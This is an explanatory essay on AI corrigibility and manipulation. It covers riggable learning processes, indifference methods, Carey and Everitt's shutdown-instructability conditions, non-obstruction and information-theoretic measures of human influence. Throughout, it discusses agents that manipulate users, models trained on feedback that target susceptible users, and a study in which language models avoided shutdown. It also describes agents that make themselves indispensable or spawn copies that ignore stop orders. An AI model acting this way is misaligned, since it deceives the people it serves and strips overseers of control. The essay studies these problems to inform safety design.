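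If the house-selling agent adopts whichever plan the user names, its learning process is riggable, because it will adopt plan 1 with probability 0.5 after the neutral wording and 0.9 after the slanted one. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to estimate V, what the user wants, doesn't have this problem. Suppose that half of all users want plan 1 and all of them say so, and that the slanted wording also gets four in five of the others to say "plan 1". The agent's probability that the user wants plan 1 should then be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, after hearing "plan 1", and zero after hearing "plan 2". The average is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, which was the agent's estimate before it asked, so slanting the question only makes the answer less informative.

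This protection works only if the agent cannot influence V. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a discussion of assistance games, gives the example of a robot that must spend energy if the human wants it to go out to work. If the robot's goal is defined by what the human says when asked, the robot will make the human say "home delivery" if it can. The discussion's remedy is that the agent's actions must not causally affect the values, for instance because the values are fixed before the agent first acts. People usually assume this without stating it.

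Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. It is easier to do well as a banker, which yields a reward of 10, than as a doctor, which yields 1. The kind of learning process depends on what the parents would say.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either of them reveals the same fact.
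- If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since either parent will say "banker" with probability one half. But it is still influenceable. In a world where the parents disagree, the choice of parent settles the career, so the facts alone can't determine the right goal.

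An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss to get the goal it prefers. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child who knows the parents' answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Asking her is worse than asking the father by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

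Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then tries to lose.

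In a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Shah describes an agent whose designers have arranged the rewards so that asking a person whether to do something always scores higher than just doing it. The agent is choosing between asking someone if they would like to try heroin and giving it to them without asking. If it gives them heroin, it will see their ecstasy and learn that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, they will refuse, and it will learn that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 points in both cases, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives them the heroin.

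Shah wonders whether the agent could choose by its current estimate of the reward and update only after it sees the result. If it began by thinking the two reward functions equally likely, asking would be worth 4 and giving would be worth 2, so it would ask. The reply in the discussion is that the current estimate already depends on what the agent has done, so the agent could have influenced it at an earlier step. Another problem is that an agent that doesn't look ahead to what it will learn sees no value in information, and it asks here only because the designers built in a bonus for asking.

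### Aiming at the answer to a different question

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write on a note in an hour can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the note. The house-selling agent could likewise aim at the answer its user would have given to one fixed, neutral question.

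They tested this in a small grid world. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. It loses 0.1 reward every turn. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. They trained an ordinary learner, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and a counterfactual learner, which aims at what the mother would say. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

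| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary learner | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

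In the top row, the ordinary learner crosses the grid to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because its learning rule doesn't let it act as a banker until it has heard the answer. This is a clear case of empty consultation. In the middle row, it avoids asking because the true answer would lower its reward, as in Armstrong's cake-or-death example. It calculates its own score as 4.9 because it still treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

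The counterfactual learner does better every time, but it asks only when it can't predict the mother's answer. Otherwise it goes straight to the result, as the predictor does.

Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make one unriggable, its designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Deciding so much in advance conflicts with the aim of keeping the agent correctable.

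### Making the agent indifferent to the answer

Another approach keeps the agent's goal unchanged but makes the agent indifferent to which answer it gets. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares two algorithms of this kind for an agent that a human may tell to shut down. Both also apply to the house sale.

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, pays the agent compensation for the answer it likes less. For each way of asking q, the designer computes

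C(q) = E[R | q, H = "plan 1"] − E[R | q, H = "plan 2"]

and adds C(q) to the agent's reward whenever the user says "plan 2". With the numbers above, following the answer "plan 1" is worth 10 + 5 = 15 and following "plan 2" is worth 6 + 5 = 11, so the compensation is 4. The agent now gets 15 after either answer and 15 from either wording, and has no reason to prefer the slanted one. It still follows the reply, because the compensation for "plan 2" is the same whatever it does next, and carrying out plan 2 is worth 11 while carrying out plan 1 is worth only 10.

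The weakness is that, before the user replies, an agent with this compensation acts as though the answer were bound to be "plan 1". Suppose it can sell to the tenants only if it drafts a contract for them before it asks, which lowers its total by 0.2. With a draft, its total is 14.8 after either answer. Without one, if the user says "plan 2", the agent can still only carry out plan 1. That is worth 10, but the compensation rises to 5 and brings the total back to 15. So the agent doesn't draft the contract, and it can't carry out plan 2 if the user chooses it. Carey and Everitt themselves worry that such an agent will build other agents to help it without making them obey a shutdown order.

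Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) repairs this. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R | do(H = "plan 1")] + E[R | do(H = "plan 2")]

The agent plans for both answers, but because an intervention sets each one, it treats its own wording as having no effect on which answer it gets. Drafting the contract is now worth 14.8 + 10.8 = 25.6, and not drafting it is worth 15 + 10 = 25, so the agent drafts it. The designer can weight the two terms differently if one answer is more likely or more important.

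Neither algorithm gives the agent a reason to inform the user. Carey and Everitt show the harm this can cause in a model where a human operator is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on. The operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may not ask. Manipulation also raises the agent's reward for its ordinary task, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction the operator gives. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get by shutting the agent down at the start.

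In this model the agent isn't trying to change the instruction, and the compensation works as designed. The instruction changes as a side effect of something the agent does for other reasons. Carey and Everitt prove that indifferent agents are safe under certain conditions, but one of those conditions is that the human remains vigilant when the agent is indifferent, meaning that the human says stop whenever stopping would be better.

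The same thing could happen in the house sale without any manipulation. Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of 0.1 for writing a paragraph that explains the tenants' position to the user. An agent that maximises U would still write it, because a better-informed answer is more likely to lead to the plan the user wants. But the algorithms remove the incentive to ask clearly along with the incentive to slant the question. An indifferent agent gains nothing from a better answer, so it would leave the paragraph out to avoid the penalty.

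### Every question influences its answer

It isn't obvious what an uninfluenced answer would be. The agent has to mention one plan before the other and decide whether to say that the developer will demolish the house. A user who isn't told this will answer differently from one who is. Even the neutral wording in the examples above depends on somebody's judgment of what is fair.

One way around this is to ask how much the answer still depends on the person. Suppose a shopper asks an AI to help choose shoes. If the shopper would have ended up with blue shoes whatever they had originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated them. A non-manipulative assistant leaves shoppers with different tastes free to buy different shoes. For the house sale, let H_v be the answer the user would have given if they had originally wanted v. If H_v is the same for every v, the agent has steered the answer.

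This comparison has to hold the agent's policy fixed, not its words, because a skilled salesman may praise the colour to one shopper and the price to another, and sell them both the blue pair. The shoe test checks that the answer still depends on what the user wants, which complements the test of dependence, which checks that the action depends on the answer. The steerer fails the shoe test if its wording gets the answer it wants from every user. The well-meaning agent that asks a clear question passes, although it has a control incentive on the answer, because its wording makes the answer depend more closely on V.

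But the all-or-nothing version is too easy to pass. With the slanted wording described earlier, one in five of the users who want plan 2 still say so. Because the answers still depend on users' wishes, the agent hasn't made the result the same for everyone, but it has overridden most of the users who disagreed with it. A usable test would have to measure how much of that dependence remains.

An innocent agent can also fail the shoe test. If the tenants have moved out and don't want the house, an honest agent will say so, and every user will then choose the developer, whatever they wanted at first. We would call this informing people, but the test can't distinguish it from steering unless we also consider whether the agent's statements were true and whether the user would be glad to have heard them.

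A harder case is an agent that changes what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a user's values and emotional weak points could gradually shift their preferences for commercial or political ends. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system then appears to serve the user's wishes. After a year of this, the user might sincerely want to sell to the developer, even if the final question is worded fairly. The shoe test can detect this if we vary what the user wanted at the beginning of the year. But it would also flag a year of good conversation that brought people with different opinions to the same view.

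So it may seem better to compare the human's values with what they would have been without the agent, as one proposal does. The proposal scores how similar the probability distribution of the human's values under the agent's policy is to the distribution if the agent had done nothing, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It then multiplies this similarity by a measure of how much power the agent gives the human, so an agent can't earn a high score by empowering people whose values it has rewritten.

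The objection is that much of the influence people want from an AI would also lower its score. An AI that taught someone the history of philosophy at their request would move their values away from the do-nothing baseline. So would an AI that protected them from propaganda, if the propaganda would otherwise have changed their values. In the extreme case, the agent might even have to manipulate people itself, to give them the values the propaganda would have given them. In the house sale, the do-nothing baseline is a user who has never thought about the tenants, so telling the user about the demolition lowers the agent's score even if the user is grateful to know.

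The person who proposed the baseline accepted this objection and regards the measure as inadequate. Shortening the comparison partly repairs it. Suppose the agent has a tiny chance of freezing for one minute, and the baseline is what the human would value during that minute. This is roughly what they value now, unless the agent is influencing them at that moment. An agent with this baseline could build its user a fortress against propaganda, because the user's values in the coming minute would be much the same with or without the next brick. But a shorter comparison is worse at detecting slow change. An agent that shifts someone's values imperceptibly each minute would score close to 1 every time, and after a year the person could have quite different values.

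Another suggestion is to allow as much influence as is normal for the task. An agent asked to teach philosophy could influence the user as much as a typical teacher does, and would check with the user before exerting more. This is close to how people judge one another, and it doesn't require zero influence. But it has a loophole if the agent can choose how to use the influence it is allowed. A propagandist might offer resources to any agent that instils certain opinions, and an agent could do this without exceeding a typical teacher's influence. Closing the loophole would require specifying what kind of influence is normal as well as how much, and the proposals so far rely on examples and judgement for that.

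### Learning which users will go along

The steerer in the house sale is imaginary, but developers do train language models on people's reactions to the models' output. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) predicted that models trained on human feedback would probably have an incentive to win raters' approval by any available means, including manipulation. It mentions authoritative language as one possible means, since raters may approve a wrong answer that sounds confident.

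*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested what happens when feedback comes from users. It used reinforcement learning to train models in several simulated settings, including one that resembled conversations with a therapist. In the simplest version, every user rewarded the model for behavior that was bad for them. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than have someone approve of a harmful habit. The researchers therefore divided the users into "gameable" ones, who gave good ratings when they shouldn't have, and others who didn't.

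The models learned to identify gameable users from cues in their earlier messages, and behaved harmfully towards them but normally with everyone else. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, and the effect showed little sign of fading at smaller fractions. Nobody had told the models to look for susceptible people, but the training rewarded good ratings, and these users gave good ratings to harmful behaviour.

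The ratings in this experiment shape the model during training, whereas the answer in the house sale chooses a plan. But the ratings still meet the conditions for a control incentive, because the model's behaviour affects them and training rewards high ratings. The result also affects how one would look for a steerer. Suppose an agent asks 98 per cent of its users a fair question and slants it for the rest. An auditor who tries the shoe test on 50 users picked at random has a 36 per cent chance of missing every affected user. Actors hired to play typical sellers might never get the slanted question if nothing in their messages suggests that they are easy to persuade.

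## Combining obedience, a vigilant human and a safe way to stop

Every question influences its answer, so a designer can't easily say which influences to forbid. Carey and Everitt largely avoid this difficulty by looking at the results of the influence. They require that the human gives the right order when it matters, that the agent obeys, and that obeying is safe. To keep the mathematics simple, they study a consultation in which the human only chooses whether to stop the agent.

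### From the first decision to the outcome

In what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem, the agent makes two decisions, with a human request in between:

Q → H → A → S → U

Q is the agent's first decision, which includes how it asks and anything else it does before the human speaks. H is the human's request, with 0 for "stop" and 1 for "carry on". A is the agent's decision after hearing the request. S is 0 if the agent and any agents it has created have actually shut down. U is the human's utility, on a scale where 0 is neutral. A policy counts as beneficial if its expected U is at least 0.

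Separating A from S lets the model represent an agent that tries to stop but can't. Suppose that before asking, the agent started copies of itself on other machines, and the copies ignore orders. It may then obey as far as it can while the copies continue its work. The model also covers a human who pulls the plug, since H can affect S directly. Unlike the basic off-switch game, the model doesn't require the human to be rational, so their request can depend in any way on what they know.

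A stop request is much simpler than a question about whom to sell a house to. Carey and Everitt think solving this restricted problem is probably the key to solving the general one, because an agent that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. They treat a long interaction as a series of such problems, one for each moment when the agent could stop.

Other versions of the problem also restrict what the agent may try to do. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent must shut down when somebody presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to bring about a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's framework has no such ban either.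 In it, an agent whose warning of a danger prompts a stop request is helping the user to stay vigilant.

### Three conditions

An agent is obedient if

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1

This means that if someone set the request to "stop" from outside, the agent would certainly shut down. A record of past conversations can't establish this. If a user enjoys every conversation and never asks the agent to stop, the record will contain no disobedience, even if the agent would have ignored such a request. Carey and Everitt use the term "obedience on distribution" for the weaker property of obeying the stop requests that people actually make.

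Vigilance is a condition on the human. Let I be everything the human knows when making the request, and let U_{S=0} be the utility that would result from shutting the agent down. The human is vigilant if

E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I] implies H = 0

A vigilant human says "stop" whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than what the agent is going to do. They may also say "stop" when there is no need. A human who always says "stop" is therefore vigilant no matter how little they know, but learning more about the agent's plans lets them interrupt it less often. An agent ensures vigilance if, under its policy, the human is vigilant with probability 1.

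An agent is cautious if

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

so that shutting it down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and they prove that it is always beneficial. When stopping is better, the vigilant human says "stop" and the obedient agent stops, so the human gets U_{S=0}. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Expected U is therefore at least E[U_{S=0}], which caution guarantees is at least 0.

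### A chatbot that wants the conversation to go on

Carey and Everitt's main example is a highly capable chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. V is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if not, and the two are equally likely. If the bot leaves the user alone (Q = 0), the request reflects what the user wants, so H = V. If it manipulates the user (Q = 1), the request comes out reversed, so H = 1 − V. The bot can always shut down if it chooses to, so S = A. The user's utility is

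U = S(2V − 1)

which is 1 if a welcome conversation continues, −1 if an unwelcome one continues, and 0 if the bot stops.

Carey and Everitt compare a bot that respects the user and obeys with one that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they say. The same equations cover a bot that respects the user but does the opposite of what they say, and one that manipulates the user but obeys.

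| Policy | If the user values the conversation | If the user doesn't | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | User says "carry on", bot carries on | User says "stop", bot stops | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert | User says "stop", bot carries on | User says "carry on", bot stops | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | User says "stop", bot stops | User says "carry on", bot carries on | −1/2 |
| Respect and invert | User says "carry on", bot stops | User says "stop", bot carries on | −1/2 |

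The bot that manipulates and obeys does exactly what each user says, like the steerer in the house sale, but its users aren't vigilant, so those who dislike the conversation no longer say "stop". With the bot that respects and inverts, those users do say "stop", but it makes no difference because the bot isn't obedient. Both policies are worse for the user than shutting the bot down at the start, which is worth 0.

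Caution is automatic in this example because stopping always leaves the user at 0. It would be necessary if the bot first persuaded the user to let it manage their medicines and kept the only copy of the schedule. Shutting the bot down would then leave the user at −5, while putting up with it would leave them at −2. A vigilant user therefore wouldn't say "stop", even though the bot would obey. Obedience and vigilance wouldn't prevent this loss, because the bot would have made itself indispensable. Caution forbids the bot from creating this situation, because E[U_{S=0}] is −5.

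A shutdown-instructable agent may still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the benefit of the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation, a vigilant human lets the agent continue. An agent that was corrigible in the usual sense would not try to manipulate people at all. Carey and Everitt instead define shutdown instructability by the agent's behaviour and its consequences, partly because an auditor can test these more easily, without access to the agent's internals or the assumption that it maximises anything.

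### Stopping at the right time without being told

The bot that manipulates and inverts is as good for the user as the honest one. It knows that it has reversed the request, so it reverses it back, learns what the user wants, and stops exactly when it should. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned. The definition resembles that of vigilance, except that the agent has to stop whether or not the human asks:

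E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I] implies P(S=0 | I) = 1

A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious is always beneficial, by the same proof as before.

The manipulative bot even counts as ensuring vigilance. Users who dislike the conversation say "carry on", but the bot then stops, so there is no harm that they failed to prevent. The bot is not obedient, though, because it would carry on talking if someone set the request to "stop" by hand.

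Shutdown alignment has an advantage over obedience because it doesn't need a human to be watching all the time. It may also serve people better when they make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an agent that infers an imperfectly rational person's preferences can do better for that person than one that follows orders literally.

Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned. Carey and Everitt also prove a partial converse. A shutdown-aligned agent has to keep the human vigilant and follow the stop requests they actually make, provided that it

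- doesn't simply shut down in every case,
- controls whether it shuts down,
- is cautious, and
- can never rule out, from what it observes, that stopping is better when the human says "stop" or has lapsed in vigilance.

The argument depends mostly on the last condition, that the agent is too uncertain about people's wishes to overrule them. An agent that can work out those wishes for itself, like the predictor in the house sale, doesn't meet this condition.

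Relying on the agent's own judgement is risky because the agent may have the wrong model of the human. In another example from Carey and Everitt, an operator wants one of three things, and the agent chooses among three matching actions. Asking honestly and following the answer is worth 2/3 to the operator. An agent playing an assistance game does slightly better by manipulating the operator in a way that shifts every answer one place round, and then undoing the shift. But another kind of operator reacts differently to the same manipulation. If the agent has guessed the wrong kind, its policy is worth −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. The honest policy is worth 2/3 with either kind.

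### If the human had wanted something else

Carey and Everitt check whether people are really in control by asking what would happen if those people changed their minds. They take this idea from Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher who named it non-obstruction in 2020. Turner starts with a set of goals that the human might have had. An agent is non-obstructive for that set if switching the agent on leaves the human at least as able to achieve each goal as leaving the agent off.

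In the house sale, a user without an agent could sell to the developer or to the tenants. The ignorer always sells to the developer, so it obstructs any user who would rather the tenants stayed. The follower obstructs neither these users nor those who prefer the developer. It doesn't need to know the user's preference in advance, because it learns this from the user's answer.

The set of goals has to exclude some. Every agent obstructs a person whose goal is that nobody should ever switch on an AI, and most designers would want an agent to obstruct a torturer. The requirement can also be too strict in ordinary cases. Suppose a user is doing very well at one goal but, on reflection, might prefer another. Advice that greatly helps with the second could set them back a little on the first. If they would then do worse on the first goal than they would have alone, a non-obstructive agent can't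 give the advice.

Carey and Everitt put the idea into their framework by changing two of its functions. One change gives the human different values, and the other gives them whatever behaviour goes with those values. For example, a user who comes to like the chatbot may also stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them,

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

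Turner compares running the agent with never having switched it on, while Carey and Everitt compare it with shutting the agent down after its first decision. The bot that holds the medicine schedule obstructs the user by Turner's standard but not by Carey and Everitt's, because carrying on at −2 is better than stopping at −5. Carey and Everitt note this loophole in their version, and it is why they need caution as a separate condition.

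The researcher Michael Dennis suggested in a comment on Turner's proposal that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this, showing that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human stays vigilant in every setting of the noise where they were vigilant before.

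One direction is straightforward. Suppose the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, and then the human changes. The agent is still obedient, because do(H=0) overrides whatever rule the human now uses to make requests, and the new values only affect what comes after the shutdown. The human is still vigilant by assumption. The agent is therefore at least as good as shutting down, by the earlier argument about the two kinds of situation.

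For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a human whom it obstructs.

- If vigilance sometimes fails, they keep the human's behaviour the same and change the values, so that the human suffers a huge loss whenever the agent carries on in a situation where it should have stopped. The same people are vigilant as before, but the lapses have become so costly that shutting down would have been better.
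- If the agent would sometimes disobey, they find a situation in which a stop request might not work. They change the human so that they say "stop" in that situation, and so that being disobeyed costs them a huge amount. A human who says "stop" is vigilant by definition, so the change is allowed.

The bot that manipulates and inverts is an example of the second case. Suppose a user just wants to be obeyed, and loses 1 if the bot carries on after a stop request and otherwise gets 0. Half the time, the bot manipulates this user into saying "stop" and then carries on, so the bot is worth −1/2 to them, compared with 0 for shutting it down. The bot is worse than shutdown for this user even though it was right about what users wanted in the original example.

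The theorem is a good reason to prefer an obedient agent to one that only guesses well, but it doesn't cover people who pay less attention once their values change, and a user who has come to trust an agent may well do so. It also allows for humans with any values, including ones who would suffer terribly from a single act of disobedience, which is why obedience and vigilance have to hold with probability 1. Something weaker might be enough if a designer only needs to protect people with a narrower range of values. Carey and Everitt accept that shutdown alignment could guarantee non-obstruction under some other restriction, but point out that a shutdown-instructable agent would then be non-obstructive too.

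### Knowing what people want before asking them

Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that produces shutdown-instructable agents whenever such a policy exists. The agent has some ordinary reward R, such as the sale price, and chooses the policy that maximises

E[R]

subject to

- P(the human is vigilant) = 1,
- P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, and
- E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Unlike a bonus for asking, these constraints can't lose out to a higher price, because the agent may only consider policies that satisfy them.

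But two of the constraints contain U, the human's true utility. Checking whether a person is vigilant requires knowing when stopping would be better for them, and checking for caution requires knowing how bad stopping would be. A designer who had U could build an agent to maximise it, and would have little reason to make the agent consult anyone. Designers wanted corrigible agents because they expected to get U wrong. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves, and agree that an algorithm that takes U as an input is not a satisfactory solution.

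Carey and Everitt reply that developers can approach vigilance and caution without knowing U in full. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or the agent could learn to describe its plan's consequences in detail. Utility or causal indifference could remove a motive to lie, and tools for inspecting a model's internals could detect lies. To support caution, a designer can penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. This requires knowing only that people would probably like to keep their options open, not exactly what they value. The formal definitions can then be used to judge these methods. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, since vigilance with probability 1 is a demanding requirement.

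The human's information, I, makes the circularity somewhat weaker than it looks. Vigilance depends only on which of two outcomes is better, so it doesn't require a full account of what the person values. One could get some evidence about which is better by showing people what the agent went on to do and asking whether they would have stopped it. This test would be imperfect, since the agent may also have influenced those later judgements. It would be useful for evaluating a finished agent, but the algorithm needs the answer for every policy the agent might adopt.

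In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) raises the practical difficulty that most advanced AI systems don't contain an explicit causal model. If a system encodes how its behaviour affects people, that information may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

Obedience doesn't involve U, but the agent has to know what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power is enough for a simple program. Abruptly switching off an agent that runs an electricity network would be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents would be useless. Carey and Everitt suggest that ideally the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

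Experiments on language models suggest that the wording of an instruction strongly affects whether a model allows itself to be shut down. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but was still 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

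In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by also explaining that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. Thorstad concludes that the original results are weak evidence of resistance when the request and the reasons for it are clear. That seems right, and it suggests that some of the apparent disobedience came from conflicting instructions. But obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense has to hold with probability 1, so even the remaining 2 per cent for Grok 4 would be a failure.

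### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi criticises work based on causal diagrams for assuming access to a human utility baseline, and tries to do without one. From the largest weight to the smallest, the five terms that Nayebi's agent maximises reward it for

1. waiting for the human's decision,
2. keeping the off switch working as well as it would have if the agent had done nothing,
3. saying only true things,
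4. having little effect on its ability to achieve a range of other goals, and
5. doing its ordinary task.

Nayebi's theorem requires certain gaps between the weights. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, B is the largest possible gain or loss on the task, and c is the smallest penalty that the fourth term gives for having any effect at all, then the gaps are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

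Suppose B is 10, c is 0.1 and the task has a weight of 1. The fourth weight then has to be above 200. The weights 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all three conditions and keep the terms in order. An agent with these weights would give up the best possible result on its task rather than act without waiting.

The rules of the off-switch game let the human switch off a waiting agent, so Nayebi can obtain obedience this way without U, but not vigilance or caution. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do people more harm than good, for example because nobody stops it when they should, and that an agent can benefit people without being corrigible. To show that the five-term agent benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutting down is safe, then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. The definition of vigilance still compares how good the action and the shutdown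 are for the human. The agent no longer has to make this comparison, but somebody has to make sure that the human is vigilant.

The third term only partly helps with vigilance. The agent gets the full reward if every sentence it says is true, and it may send no message. The house-selling agent could collect this reward without mentioning the tenants. Nayebi replies that the fourth term would block true statements that steer people towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it would also block a misleading silence depends on which other goals the designer included in that term.

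Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, to agents that create copies with the same five terms, and to terms the agent has learned imperfectly. The chance of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible then has an upper limit that grows in proportion to the errors. The guarantee that people benefit overall is weaker. Nayebi says it is meaningful when the worst total result of behaving safely is worth at least as much as the best result of any single round, which must be rare for real tasks.

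### From "stop" to an open question

In the house sale, the user has more to decide than whether to stop the agent. Suppose they can answer "plan 1", "plan 2" or "don't sell", and that not selling is worth 0 to them, plan 1 is worth 3 and plan 2 is worth 10. An agent that obeys "don't sell" but carries out plan 1 after any other answer is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, and stopping it is safe. The user is vigilant too, since they would never be better off with no sale. So the agent is shutdown instructable, even though its question about the two plans is empty, since a user who answers "plan 2" still gets plan 1.

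We can fix this by requiring obedience to every answer. Let F(h) be the set of actions that count as following the answer h. The condition is then

P(A is in F(h) | do(H=h)) = 1 for every h

Four of the six test agents (the ignorer, the contrarian, the predictor and the trifler) fail it. But someone has to specify F for every possible answer, whereas for a stop request they only have to define shutting down.

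Vigilance changes more than obedience does when the human is choosing a plan instead of deciding whether to shut the system down. In a shutdown problem, the only human mistake that matters is failing to say "stop". If in doubt, the human can say it, and the outcome will be no worse than neutral. When the human has to choose a plan, there may be no such safe answer, and every wrong answer leads to a worse outcome than the right one.

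If "don't sell" remains available, a weak form of the guarantee of benefit still holds. Suppose the agent follows every answer, not selling is safe, and the user names a plan only if it is at least as good for them as not selling. Then Carey and Everitt's proof still works, and the user's expected utility is at least 0. But the steerer satisfies these conditions too. It words its question so that the user says "plan 1", and the user gets 3 instead of 10. The user has no reason to say "don't sell", because 3 is better than no sale.

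To exclude the steerer, vigilance would have to mean that the user names a plan only if no other plan would be better for them, given what they know. This is much more demanding, because the user has to compare all the plans. If the agent doesn't mention that a third buyer would pay a high price and keep the tenants, the user can't name the plan of selling to that buyer.

Even this stronger condition judges users by what they know, so an agent can satisfy it by keeping them ignorant. Suppose that plan 1 is now worth 10 to the user, unless the developer intends to demolish the house, in which case it is worth 0. Plan 2 is worth 6. The developer intends demolition for one in five sales, and the agent always knows the developer's intention but never tells the user. Without that information, plan 1 is worth 8 on average, so "plan 1" is the right answer and the user passes as vigilant. If the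 agent told them, they would choose plan 2 when demolition was planned and get an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. By staying silent, the agent leaves them 1.2 worse off on average, although it follows every answer and the user makes no mistake. Carey lists as open the closely related question of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information the human needs to stay vigilant.

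## Measuring how much influence the human has

Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience has to hold with probability 1, so an agent that follows 99 answers in 100 fails it, as does one that ignores every answer. The shoe test is too lenient, because an agent that steers users with its wording passes if even a few of them resist. A numerical measure of influence could distinguish these cases. Some researchers have proposed measuring how much information passes from the human to the agent, and others how much better the human does as a result.

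### Bits from the answer to the action

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the user is equally likely to say "plan 1" and "plan 2", someone who hasn't heard the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. If one of the two answers has probability p, the uncertainty is

b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when p is one half and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. For the answer H and the action A it is

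I(H; A) = Σ P(h, a) log₂ [ P(h, a) / (P(h) P(a)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of an answer and an action. Suppose the house-selling agent follows the answer 90 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only which plan it carried out can guess the answer with 90 per cent confidence, which leaves b(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The action has therefore carried 0.53 bits about the answer. An agent that follows the answer 99 per cent of the time would carry 0.92 bits, and one that follows it half the time would carry none.

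A log of past sales isn't enough to calculate the human's influence in this way, since it would give even the predictor nearly 1 bit. We need the probability of each action when someone sets the answer by hand. A rule that gives the probability of each output for each input is called a channel. Its capacity, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains, is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce while the channel itself stays the same. For consultation this is

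C = max over P(h) of I(H; A), with A following P(A | do(H=h))

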